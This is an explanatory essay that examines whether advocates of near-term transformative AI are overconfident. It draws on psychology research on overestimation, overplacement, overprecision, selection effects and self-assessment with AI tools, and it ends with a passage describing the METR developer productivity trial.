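# Do advocates of transformative AI overestimate their own insight? The evidence from research on expert overconfidence

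## What the charge says and how it can be divided into testable claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. People often discuss it together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Some people argue publicly that transformative AI is likely within a decade or two. Their critics charge that they overestimate their own foresight. The dispute is therefore partly about AI and partly about how well people who predict a technology's future can judge their own foresight. Psychologists have studied that kind of judgement for decades as part of research on overconfidence, and their methods can be used to test the charge.

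### Who the advocates are

An "advocate" here is someone who publicly argues that transformative AI is likely within a decade or two, whether they welcome or fear it. A "sceptic" is someone who publicly argues that it is unlikely in that time, or that its effects will be ordinary.

Advocates under this definition disagree about a lot. Some lead AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could arrive as early as 2026, Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Others are independent forecasters. The AI Futures Project released a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and in one of its two endings an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who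 co-wrote it, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026). Still others warn of catastrophe from inside the companies. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said publicly in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, Fortune (2026) reported.

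Most advocates share a picture that the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks into three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that the world will change radically very soon afterwards, without the decades that electricity needed. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about how fast and how far it will go. He largely accepts the direction but doubts the speed and scale, so a person can be a sceptic by the definition above and still concede much of the advocates' case.

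Certainty varies a lot within each camp. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates "strong" advocates, who hold that the transformation must come, from "weak" ones, who hold that it probably will. Strong sceptics think nobody can meaningfully predict technology over the long run, while weak sceptics make long-run predictions using different models that predict slower change. Fisher and Severini also argue that the disagreement depends on questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. If they are right, knowing how to build AI does not by itself qualify anyone to say what AI will do to society. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, thinks optimists and pessimists differ in mood more than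 on technical points, and that he attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

A few advocates explicitly claim special insight. The plainest example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote after leaving OpenAI. He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen, and he counted himself among them. He called them the smartest people he had ever met. He also wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they were right about the next few years, which his critics tend to leave out.

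Other advocates don't claim rare insight. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) presents it as common sense that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. This still implies that people who reject the argument have missed something obvious.

### The charge and the opposite complaint

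In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accused the technology giants of cultivating a "myth of super-smart men" whose creations most people cannot comprehend. They succeeded so well, he wrote, that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

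Gary Marcus makes a different charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks the loudest people warning of doom "oversold generative AI" and so made the companies more powerful than they deserve to be. This accuses them of bias in one direction, which could be true even of people who don't think highly of themselves. Pinker instead objects to false precision, where a number suggests more knowledge than the person giving it has. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling odds of extinction like Alexander's "moods with decimal points".

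Many researchers see the company leaders' predictions as marketing, according to Fortune's 2025 report. That accusation doesn't belong on this list, because a person who knowingly exaggerates to raise money is misleading others rather than misjudging his own insight. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings of danger are not marketing, because several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and experts outside the companies worry just as much. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. This is decent evidence that the belief is sincere and that more than a few hundred people hold it, but it doesn't rebut the charge of overconfidence, which already assumes that the belief is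 sincere.

Advocates complain in turn that experts dismissed them for years and faced no consequences for being wrong. Aschenbrenner writes that people had "derided as crazy" those who saw the recent advances coming. In a letter to Pinker, a prominent critic, Alexander writes that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and that better models followed each time. The 2022 argument was partly about whether larger models would stop failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two on a table, which GPT-4 could do. Because an opponent chose these examples, they are not a fair sample of Pinker's judgement, but they show that a sceptic can misjudge the future too.

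Alexander had also accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, namely that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied calling Alexander names and defended calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", arguing that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. That distinction is fair, but the charge of overconfidence blurs it because people use a claim about a person against an idea. Whether this is ever legitimate is a separate question, related to the choice of past cases to compare AI with.

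### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists long used one word for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, sorted them into three.

Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is. A forecaster who believes eight of her last ten predictions came true, when five did, overestimates herself. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being surer of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants, and people often show it by giving too narrow a range for an estimate.

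These mistakes don't always occur together, and sometimes they run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. (They explain this with a mathematical model that doesn't assume vanity.) Overprecision seems to be the most persistent of the three. Forecasting AI is presumably a difficult task, so if advocates behave like ordinary experimental subjects, we would expect them to be too sure of their forecasts but to rank themselves too low relative to others. Ball charges that they rank themselves too high, and showing that their forecast ranges are too narrow would not establish that.

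Researchers can test for overprecision by measuring calibration or, for numerical forecasts, interval coverage. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain about 80% of outcomes. If they contain only half, the ranges were too narrow.

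Researchers often summarise a record of yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a forecaster says 90% for each of a long series of events and 70% of them happen, her average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21.

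The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so it does not isolate overconfidence. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but almost useless. A poor Brier score may therefore mean that a forecaster was too sure, or only that she knew little.

None of these tools works on a question that has no answer yet. If humanity is still here in ten years, that will hardly refute Hubinger's figure, since a 10% chance of extinction leaves up to a 90% chance of survival. Such numbers do not express great certainty, though Pinker may be right that they have no good basis. Alexander's odds leave at least two chances in three that AI does not wipe out humanity. By contrast, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September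 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI", which, taken at face value, leaves no room for error.

### An invented example

Three people forecast the best score any AI will reach by the end of the year on a benchmark, a standard test marked from 0 to 100. Each gives a middle estimate and an 80% range, and guesses their own rank among the three. The best score turns out to be 70.

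| Forecaster | Middle estimate | 80% range | Expected rank | Error | Range contains 70? | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, an advocate | 50 | 45–55 | 1st | 20 too low | No | 2nd |
| Ben, a sceptic | 35 | 15–75 | 3rd | 35 too low | Yes | 3rd |
| Chloe, neither | 80 | 74–86 | 2nd | 10 too high | No | 1st |

AI progressed faster than even Ana expected, so a critic who accused her of hype would be wrong, and she might well feel vindicated. But she gave an 80% chance to a range ten points wide, and the result landed fifteen points outside it. She also expected to beat both of the others, and Chloe beat her. So Ana looks overprecise, because her range seems too narrow as well as too low, and she overplaced herself. Having been too cautious about AI doesn't excuse either.

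Ben had the worst middle estimate of the three, but his range was wide enough to include the answer, and he knew he would come last. He was ignorant but not overconfident. Chloe's estimate was the closest, but her range was still too narrow, and she ranked herself too low.

One result can't show that a forecaster is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated person's 80% ranges miss one time in five. Over ten unrelated questions, five or fewer of that person's ranges would contain the outcome only about 3% of the time, so ten questions begin to be informative. But questions about AI are seldom unrelated. One year of unexpectedly fast progress can push all ten outcomes above their ranges, and the ten misses are then closer to a single mistake about speed.

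Real forecasters resemble Ana more than the popular picture of the advocate suggests. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for hype. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his formal forecasts. Three results were inside his ranges and two were outside, both because he had expected much too little. For instance, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Five forecasts are too few to call him overprecise. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated person would miss at least two about a quarter of the time.

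Overconfidence sometimes shows before the results are known. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI up to 2027, such as what share of the entrants in a programming contest the best system would outscore. In a 2025 update, he reported that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. He found overconfidence on every question he asked. A well-calibrated group might look overconfident on one question through bad luck, but not on all of them. His respondents were not all advocates, so the overconfidence looks more like a general human failing than one specific to advocates.

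### The questions for the evidence

The charge, then, comes down to four questions that evidence could answer.

1. Are advocates too certain? Calibration and interval coverage bear on this, for forecasts whose outcomes are known.
2. Do they lean in one direction? Their errors may fall mostly on the side of too much progress or of too little, and the answer may differ between what AI can do and what it does to the economy.
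3. Do they wrongly rank themselves above others? This takes two measurements, the rank they expect and the rank they earn. A boast supplies only one of them.
4. Is any of this worse in them than in sceptics and other experts? If everyone who makes forecasts gives ranges that are too narrow, then narrow ranges are a reason to discount all forecasts of AI, including forecasts that little will change.

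## How overconfidence can arise without any motive

Some of the overconfidence that critics tend to attribute to AI advocates' vanity or financial interest would arise even among honest people with nothing to gain. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Those who become public advocates are also not a random sample of everyone who has thought about the question.

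### A student who doesn't know her score

In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy imagine a student who has just finished a ten-question quiz and hasn't seen her mark. They split her score in two:

X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz, so it is high when the quiz is easy. L is her own skill and luck compared with everyone else's. Beforehand she expects an average of m and has no reason to think herself better or worse than others, so she expects m for herself too. Taking the quiz gives her a feeling about how it went:

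Y = X + E

E is an error that averages zero. Because the feeling is unreliable, Bayes's rule (the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence) puts her best guess somewhere between m and Y. How far she should move from m depends on the variances vS, vL and vE, which measure how widely she thinks each part could vary:

Best guess of her own score = m + (Y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

Best guess of someone else's score = m + (Y − m) × vS / (vS + vL + vE)

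The second fraction is smaller because her own skill and luck tell her nothing about anybody else's. If the quiz felt terrible, some of that may just be her. (The 2008 article prints the second fraction where the first belongs, but the slip is harmless. The argument needs only that people move part of the way from their expectation towards the evidence, and further for themselves than for others.)

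Suppose she expected to score 5 but scored 2, and her feeling about how she did is accurate. Let vS be 4 and the other two variances 2 each. For herself she moves three quarters of the way from 5 to 2 and guesses 2.75. For others she moves half of the way and guesses 3.5. So she overestimates her score, and if the average was also 2, she wrongly believes that she did worse than the rest. If the quiz was easy and everybody scored 8, she guesses 7.25 for herself and 6.5 for others, so she underestimates her score but thinks she beat them. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate on hard tasks and underestimate on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and here it comes from sensible reasoning with poor information.

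Moore and Healy tried this on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes and earned money for accurately guessing their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, their shorter paper on the same experiment, gives the averages, which appear here beside the invented case.

| | Expected beforehand | Actual own score | Guess for self | Guess for other person |
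|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hard quiz | 5 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Invented easy quiz | 5 | 8 | 7.25 | 6.5 |
| Students, hard quizzes | 5.63 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Students, easy quizzes | 5.16 | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |

Before they started, the students showed no sign of thinking they were better than the other person. Their predicted scores averaged 5.36 for both over all the quizzes. Practice helped little, since their errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. The model predicts this, because someone who already reasons well from poor information has little to correct.

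Across the 18 quizzes, those that produced more overestimation produced less overplacement (a correlation of −0.64). Within a single quiz, though, students who overestimated themselves more also tended to overplace themselves more (+0.29 on average). This matters for judging individuals, because a hard subject can make a group too modest about its rank on average while a few of its members overrate both their performance and their rank.

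### The Dunning-Kruger effect and regression to the mean

The same arithmetic complicates a famous claim by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In 1999 they reported that the people who did worst on a test overrated themselves most, and they argued that unskilled people lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes.

Part of that pattern appears whenever self-estimates are imperfectly correlated with actual scores. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, simulated 5,000 people with a true score and an estimate of their own score, correlated at 0.55. Both had an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15. A simulated person who scores 35 guesses about 42 on average, and one who scores 65 guesses about 58. Low scorers therefore overrate themselves and high scorers underrate themselves, even though the simulation includes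 no psychological process.

When two measures correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some people score at the bottom of a test partly because they had bad luck that day, so their self-estimates, which reflect how they usually do, look inflated by comparison.

Regression alone would make the worst and best performers misjudge themselves by equal amounts, but in the classic result the worst are much further off. Joachim Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that a general habit of rating oneself above average would explain the difference. The simulation can produce this imbalance without assuming that unskilled people are especially blind to their own ability. If we add 7 points to every self-estimate, the person who scored 35 overrates herself by about 14 points, while the person who scored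 65 is almost exactly right.

Even if the critique is right, a correlation of 0.55 means that people are fairly poor judges of their scores, and low scorers might still be worse judges than high scorers. To show that, researchers would have to find something the simulation doesn't produce, such as self-estimates that vary more among low scorers. Experiments on expertise provide more direct evidence on this question. But a critic who found that the least accurate AI forecasters overrate themselves most would have learned very little, because almost any group of forecasters would show the same pattern, whichever side they were on.

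### Is forecasting AI a hard task?

People who find a task hard can rank themselves very low. In one experiment that Moore and Healy describe, students about to take a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. They took their own ignorance into account but not their opponent's. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, counted himself among the few who understood AI. If advocates do overplace themselves on a task as hard as forecasting AI, that needs a further explanation.

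The task may not feel hard to advocates. In the model, "hard" means harder than the person expected, and Alexander presents the main argument as common sense. A forecaster whose early predictions came out better than she expected is like the student after an easy quiz. She credits part of her success to her own skill, assumes that others did less well, and overplaces herself if they did just as well. This can develop over time, as it does in driving, where beginners think they are worse than average and experienced drivers think they are better. A sceptic who has watched several technology booms collapse and finds the current one just as easy to see through could make the same error.

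Motives such as loyalty to a group could also explain overplacement. Moore and Healy call motivational effects on confidence "real and robust" and say that their theory can't account for them. Some advocates may also in fact rank high, in which case there is no overplacement to explain.

### Selection among people

So far the errors have belonged to individuals. A group can also be wrong on average because of who joins it.

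Suppose 1,000 people estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and the best estimate from all the evidence is 2050. Everyone reasons honestly but has incomplete information, so their estimates form a bell curve centered on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. The group as a whole has no bias. Now suppose the 50 people with the earliest dates find the matter urgent and become advocates, while the other 950 do not.

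In a bell curve, the 5% at either end lie on average 2.06 standard deviations from the middle. The 50 advocates therefore give an average date of about 2029, which is 21 years too early, though they made the same kind of mistake as everyone else. If the 50 people with the latest dates become professional sceptics, their average is about 2071. The public then watches a debate between two camps about four decades apart and hears nothing from the people in the middle.

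Real selection is weaker, because people also take up a cause through friends, jobs or temperament. But if the correlation between how early a person's predicted date is and how strongly advocacy attracts her is 0.5, the 5% most attracted are still too early by about one standard deviation, or ten years, which is a large error to arise without any motive.

People who think AGI is feasible soon are presumably more likely to choose it as a career, and there is some old evidence of this among researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated analysis of past public predictions, found that the median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI around two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. But the sample since 2000 had only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, and AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers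 may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more about it.

A second filter affects which opinions get recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, since the others don't expect it to exist by then. Anyone who collects predictions from the books therefore finds only the early ones.

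The obvious remedy is to survey people whether or not they have spoken up. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did roughly this in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part. This approach avoids selecting for advocacy, but it still selects for people who went into AI research. Selection also affects forecasting groups. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, describes the forecasting team Samotsvety as more selected for interest in AI than superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters were selected for their skill at predicting near-term events, which may not carry over to a radically new technology.

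This arithmetic assumes that the crowd's average forecast is correct, which is the weakest part of the argument. If the right answer in the example were 2029, the advocates would be correct on average and the majority's forecasts would be two decades too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had in summer 2025. This shift doesn't prove the advocates right, but it makes it risky to treat distance from the average as a measure of error.

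### Selection among arguments

Selection also affects which arguments get made. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to explain why high estimates of catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070, made him uneasy, though he thought the risk important and put it at around 10% himself. One of his main reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no comparable community had spent as long looking for counterarguments. People who initially find the whole idea absurd rarely devote their careers to refuting it.

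Some of his colleagues compared this with Christian apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so the apologists have a prepared answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded person inside the community will feel that the other side has lost. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The comparison doesn't show that the belief is false, because defenders of evolution also have long lists of prepared answers to creationists, and they are right.

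*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts the economist Philip Trammell's account of how such a community can come to feel secure. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find it weak leave. Those who stay raise their objections, hear a second round, and so on. Suppose 1,000 people start and each round persuades 70% of those who hear it. Only 240 people hear the fifth round, and 168 of them still believe the claim afterwards. Each of the 832 who left rejected a round that 70% of its hearers accepted, so the believers can truthfully tell any one sceptic that most people who know the reply to her objection find it convincing. Yet if all 1,000 had heard every round, and one unconvincing round was enough to lose a person, over 80% would still have rejected the claim.

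The numbers come out the same whether the claim is true or false, so "Most people who have studied this agree with us" is weak evidence when people choose how long to study. The same applies when those who studied longest are committed sceptics.

Both accounts drew good replies. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, told Sempere that people had argued about the question for decades, and that an imbalance of effort matters much less after a thousand arguments have been found than before the tenth. He added that machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who worry about AI and have every incentive to find reasons to think their field is safe. MIRI's history also fits badly with a simple selection story, since its founders set out to build AGI as fast as possible and later changed their minds.

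Sempere answered that nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". He had a fair point that the two sides don't put in equal effort, but the MIRI employee had a fair point too. If having many arguments for a view counts against it merely because there are many, its holders can never make their case. A critic who discounts their arguments needs some account of why there are so many. Sempere himself thought that proofs and direct observation should still move him, and that vague chains of reasoning should move him much less. This seems about right, and it means that selection matters most where the evidence is weakest. For example, an AI's results on a mathematics test are hard to filter, but people mostly have to rely on arguments to judge whether a more capable successor would seize power.

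A reader of Trammell's account raised a different problem. If believers are just the people whom no argument has yet put off, one more good objection should change the minds of a large share of them (30%, on the numbers above). Committed believers in fringe ideas usually resist such objections, which suggests that something besides innocent filtering sustains their belief. Researchers could run the same test on advocates and sceptics of AI by showing each camp a strong new argument against its view and counting how many people change their minds.

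### Ranges that are too narrow

Selection can explain why a group's dates are too early, but not why anyone in the group would be too sure of her date. Moore and Healy acknowledge that the model of the quiz doesn't explain this either. Their students gave ranges that they thought had about a 90% chance of containing the score, but the ranges contained it only 73% of the time. Moore and Healy also measured the students' personality, gender, narcissism and cognitive ability, and found no significant link between these and any of the three forms of overconfidence.

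Information made more difference. Before the students had seen any of the questions on a quiz, their ranges for the scores contained the actual score 55% of the time. After they had taken the quiz, the figure was about 85%, which was still slightly too low. Anyone who forecasts transformative AI is in a position like that of the students before they saw the questions.

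## Experiments on how knowledge affects self-assessment

Moore and Healy's students estimated their scores more accurately after they had seen the questions. By the same logic, people who know AI well should be good judges of how well they understand it. Critics of the advocates tend to suspect that working in a field, or merely feeling expert in it, makes people overconfident. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas, and the results depend heavily on whether they measured what people knew or what people thought they knew.

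### Claiming to know things that do not exist

One way to catch people overrating their knowledge is to ask them about things that don't exist. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports five studies that did this, with 570 participants by the British Psychological Society's count. People rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with a list of financial terms, including a few invented ones such as "annualized credit". Those who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and they could easily test AI forecasters for it.

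People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes a version of the experiment in which 49 participants were warned that some of the terms would be fake. The self-described experts still overclaimed more.

The results so far are correlations, and people who choose high ratings on every scale could produce them even if feeling expert had no effect of its own. The last study addresses this problem by giving participants an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable afterward and then claimed to recognize more places that do not exist. Because the researchers decided who took which quiz, the feeling of expertise probably caused the extra claims. Some of these claims may be reasonable,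 since someone who has just recognized every town on a list has some reason to think that the next vaguely familiar name is also a real town.

Nine years later, the same researchers separated the effects of actual and self-perceived expertise. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that true experts overclaim less and self-perceived experts overclaim more. Real knowledge protected people most when they also thought of themselves as experts. A boast like Aschenbrenner's is therefore hard to interpret, because it shows only that he felt expert. We would still need to know how much he knew, since true experts overclaim much less than others who feel expert.

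It also matters which subject a person knows. An engineer who trains AI models is an expert in that work and, judging by these findings, should be fairly good at recognizing an invented technical term from it. That ability may not extend to economic growth or the history of technology. Beginners in those subjects are also at risk of claiming to know invented terms, if *Learning More Than You Can Know* is right that introductory teaching leads people to overestimate their knowledge. The same is true of an economist who has read one good primer on neural networks.

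### Feeling entitled to a closed mind

Overconfidence does more harm if confident people also listen less. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that they do, because social norms allow experts to be somewhat dogmatic, and called this the earned dogmatism effect. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one of their experiments, in which 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge. Those who took the easy test then gave less open-minded answers about how they treat other views.

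With 25 people in each group, an experiment this small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate its size. Robert Calin-Jageman reran some of the experiments and concluded in 2018 that the effect occurs with only some of the methods Ottati's team had used to make people feel expert.

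This evidence only weakly supports a claim about people who have felt expert for years. An easy quiz makes people feel expert without the experience of being wrong, which anyone who has worked in AI for a decade has had many times. Earned dogmatism would also apply at least as well to sceptics. Under the norm that Ottati and colleagues describe, a professor with forty years in cognitive science is presumably entitled to be more dogmatic than a 25-year-old who has just left an AI company.

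### Explaining how a zip works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known work on a related error in 2002, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again, and the ratings fell. The first study used only 16 graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil repeated the result with other groups in a series of twelve studies. People were much more accurate about whether they knew facts, procedures such as recipes, or the plots of films.

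The illusion should worry anyone who has an opinion about whether and how AI will transform an economy. "AI will automate AI research, and then progress will accelerate" feels like an explanation, and so does "real-world bottlenecks will slow everything down". People who hold either view might find that they can't explain it once they have to write out each step. Some advocates have written out the steps, as the *AI 2027* scenario does at length, but someone who knows a scenario well may mistake familiarity with the story for knowledge of the mechanism.

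There are reasons to be careful with the analogy. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for things whose working parts people can see, and nobody can see the working parts of a neural network in that way. More importantly, losing the illusion may not change what people believe. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that after people had to explain how a political policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and held more moderate views about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with larger samples, the ratings of understanding fell again but the political views didn't change. If forecasts of AI are like political views in this respect, an advocate or a sceptic could discover that he understands much less than he thought and still make the same predictions.

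### Logic questions with ChatGPT

Unlike the experiments above, a more recent one involved AI, and journalists have used it to suggest that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), later published in Computers in Human Behavior, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was available beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

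Participants who used AI scored 12.98 on average, against 9.45 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had scored 16.50 on average. A second study added a group without AI and offered participants extra money for accurate self-assessment.

| | Participants | Actual score out of 20 | Believed score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
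| First study, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Press accounts leave out the bottom row, which shows that people without AI overrated themselves by just as much. AI raised both people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about three and a half points, so the second study provides no evidence that using AI made people more overconfident on average.

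Using AI did change who was overconfident. Without AI, low scorers misjudged themselves as Kruger and Dunning had described, even in a statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues built to allow for regression to the mean. With AI, that pattern largely disappeared, partly because the scores clustered around 14.

Participants in the first study also placed themselves, on average, at about the 69th percentile of the people taking part, when the true average has to be about the 50th. So they overplaced themselves as well as overestimating their scores, a combination that Moore and Healy's model doesn't predict when people do worse than they expected. Participants had expected to score 15.96 on average, and under that model their guesses afterwards should have fallen towards the true average of 12.98, but they rose slightly. The task evidently felt easy, perhaps because they kept getting fluent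 answers, and that ease would also explain the overplacement.

Participants also overestimated ChatGPT, thinking it would have scored 17.74 on its own when it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. This is the paper's closest finding to what critics accuse the advocates of, though it concerns one 2024 model's performance on one test.

### Does AI literacy make it worse?

The finding that made headlines came from a questionnaire at the end, in which participants rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their skill in using it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 among the AI users in the second. "Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", said Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive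 performance*. A commentary published by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, described these participants as people who "possess greater technical knowledge about AI", although the questionnaire recorded only how they rated their own knowledge.

Participants rated their own technical knowledge in a questionnaire, and nobody tested it. The result therefore seems related to those of the overclaiming studies, in which self-perceived experts did badly and true experts did better. Fernandes and colleagues list this as a limitation. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the logic problems, so someone who wrongly believed she had just scored 18 with ChatGPT's help might well have rated her understanding of AI more highly as a result.

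The effect is also small. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The average participant overestimated by 3.5 questions, and a person one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated by roughly 0.8 of a question more. The other two kinds of self-rated literacy were more weakly correlated with overestimation, and three of the four correlations were not statistically significant.

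The few experiments on teaching AI literacy suggest that it does not do the harm we would expect if AI literacy itself caused overconfidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes lessons that improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. A shorter course that another team tested in 2025 failed to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT, but that result is not evidence that the course did harm.

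There is better evidence that AI can raise confidence through what it tells people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed. In another experiment, longer explanations from an AI made people trust its answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a more extreme case. Without AI, participants admitted ignorance 44% of the time and were accurate 27% of the time. With AI advice, these figures fell to 3% and 9%, and paying participants to be accurate raised them only to 8% and 16%.

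Advocates who work with AI all day are presumably exposed to a lot of this, and so are quite a few sceptics by now. Koch also warns that the direct evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks, mostly law-school logic, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Professionals' ordinary work is a better place than law-school problems to look for overconfidence among people who know a technology well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied such work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial run at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large public software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use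 of AI.

Before each flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

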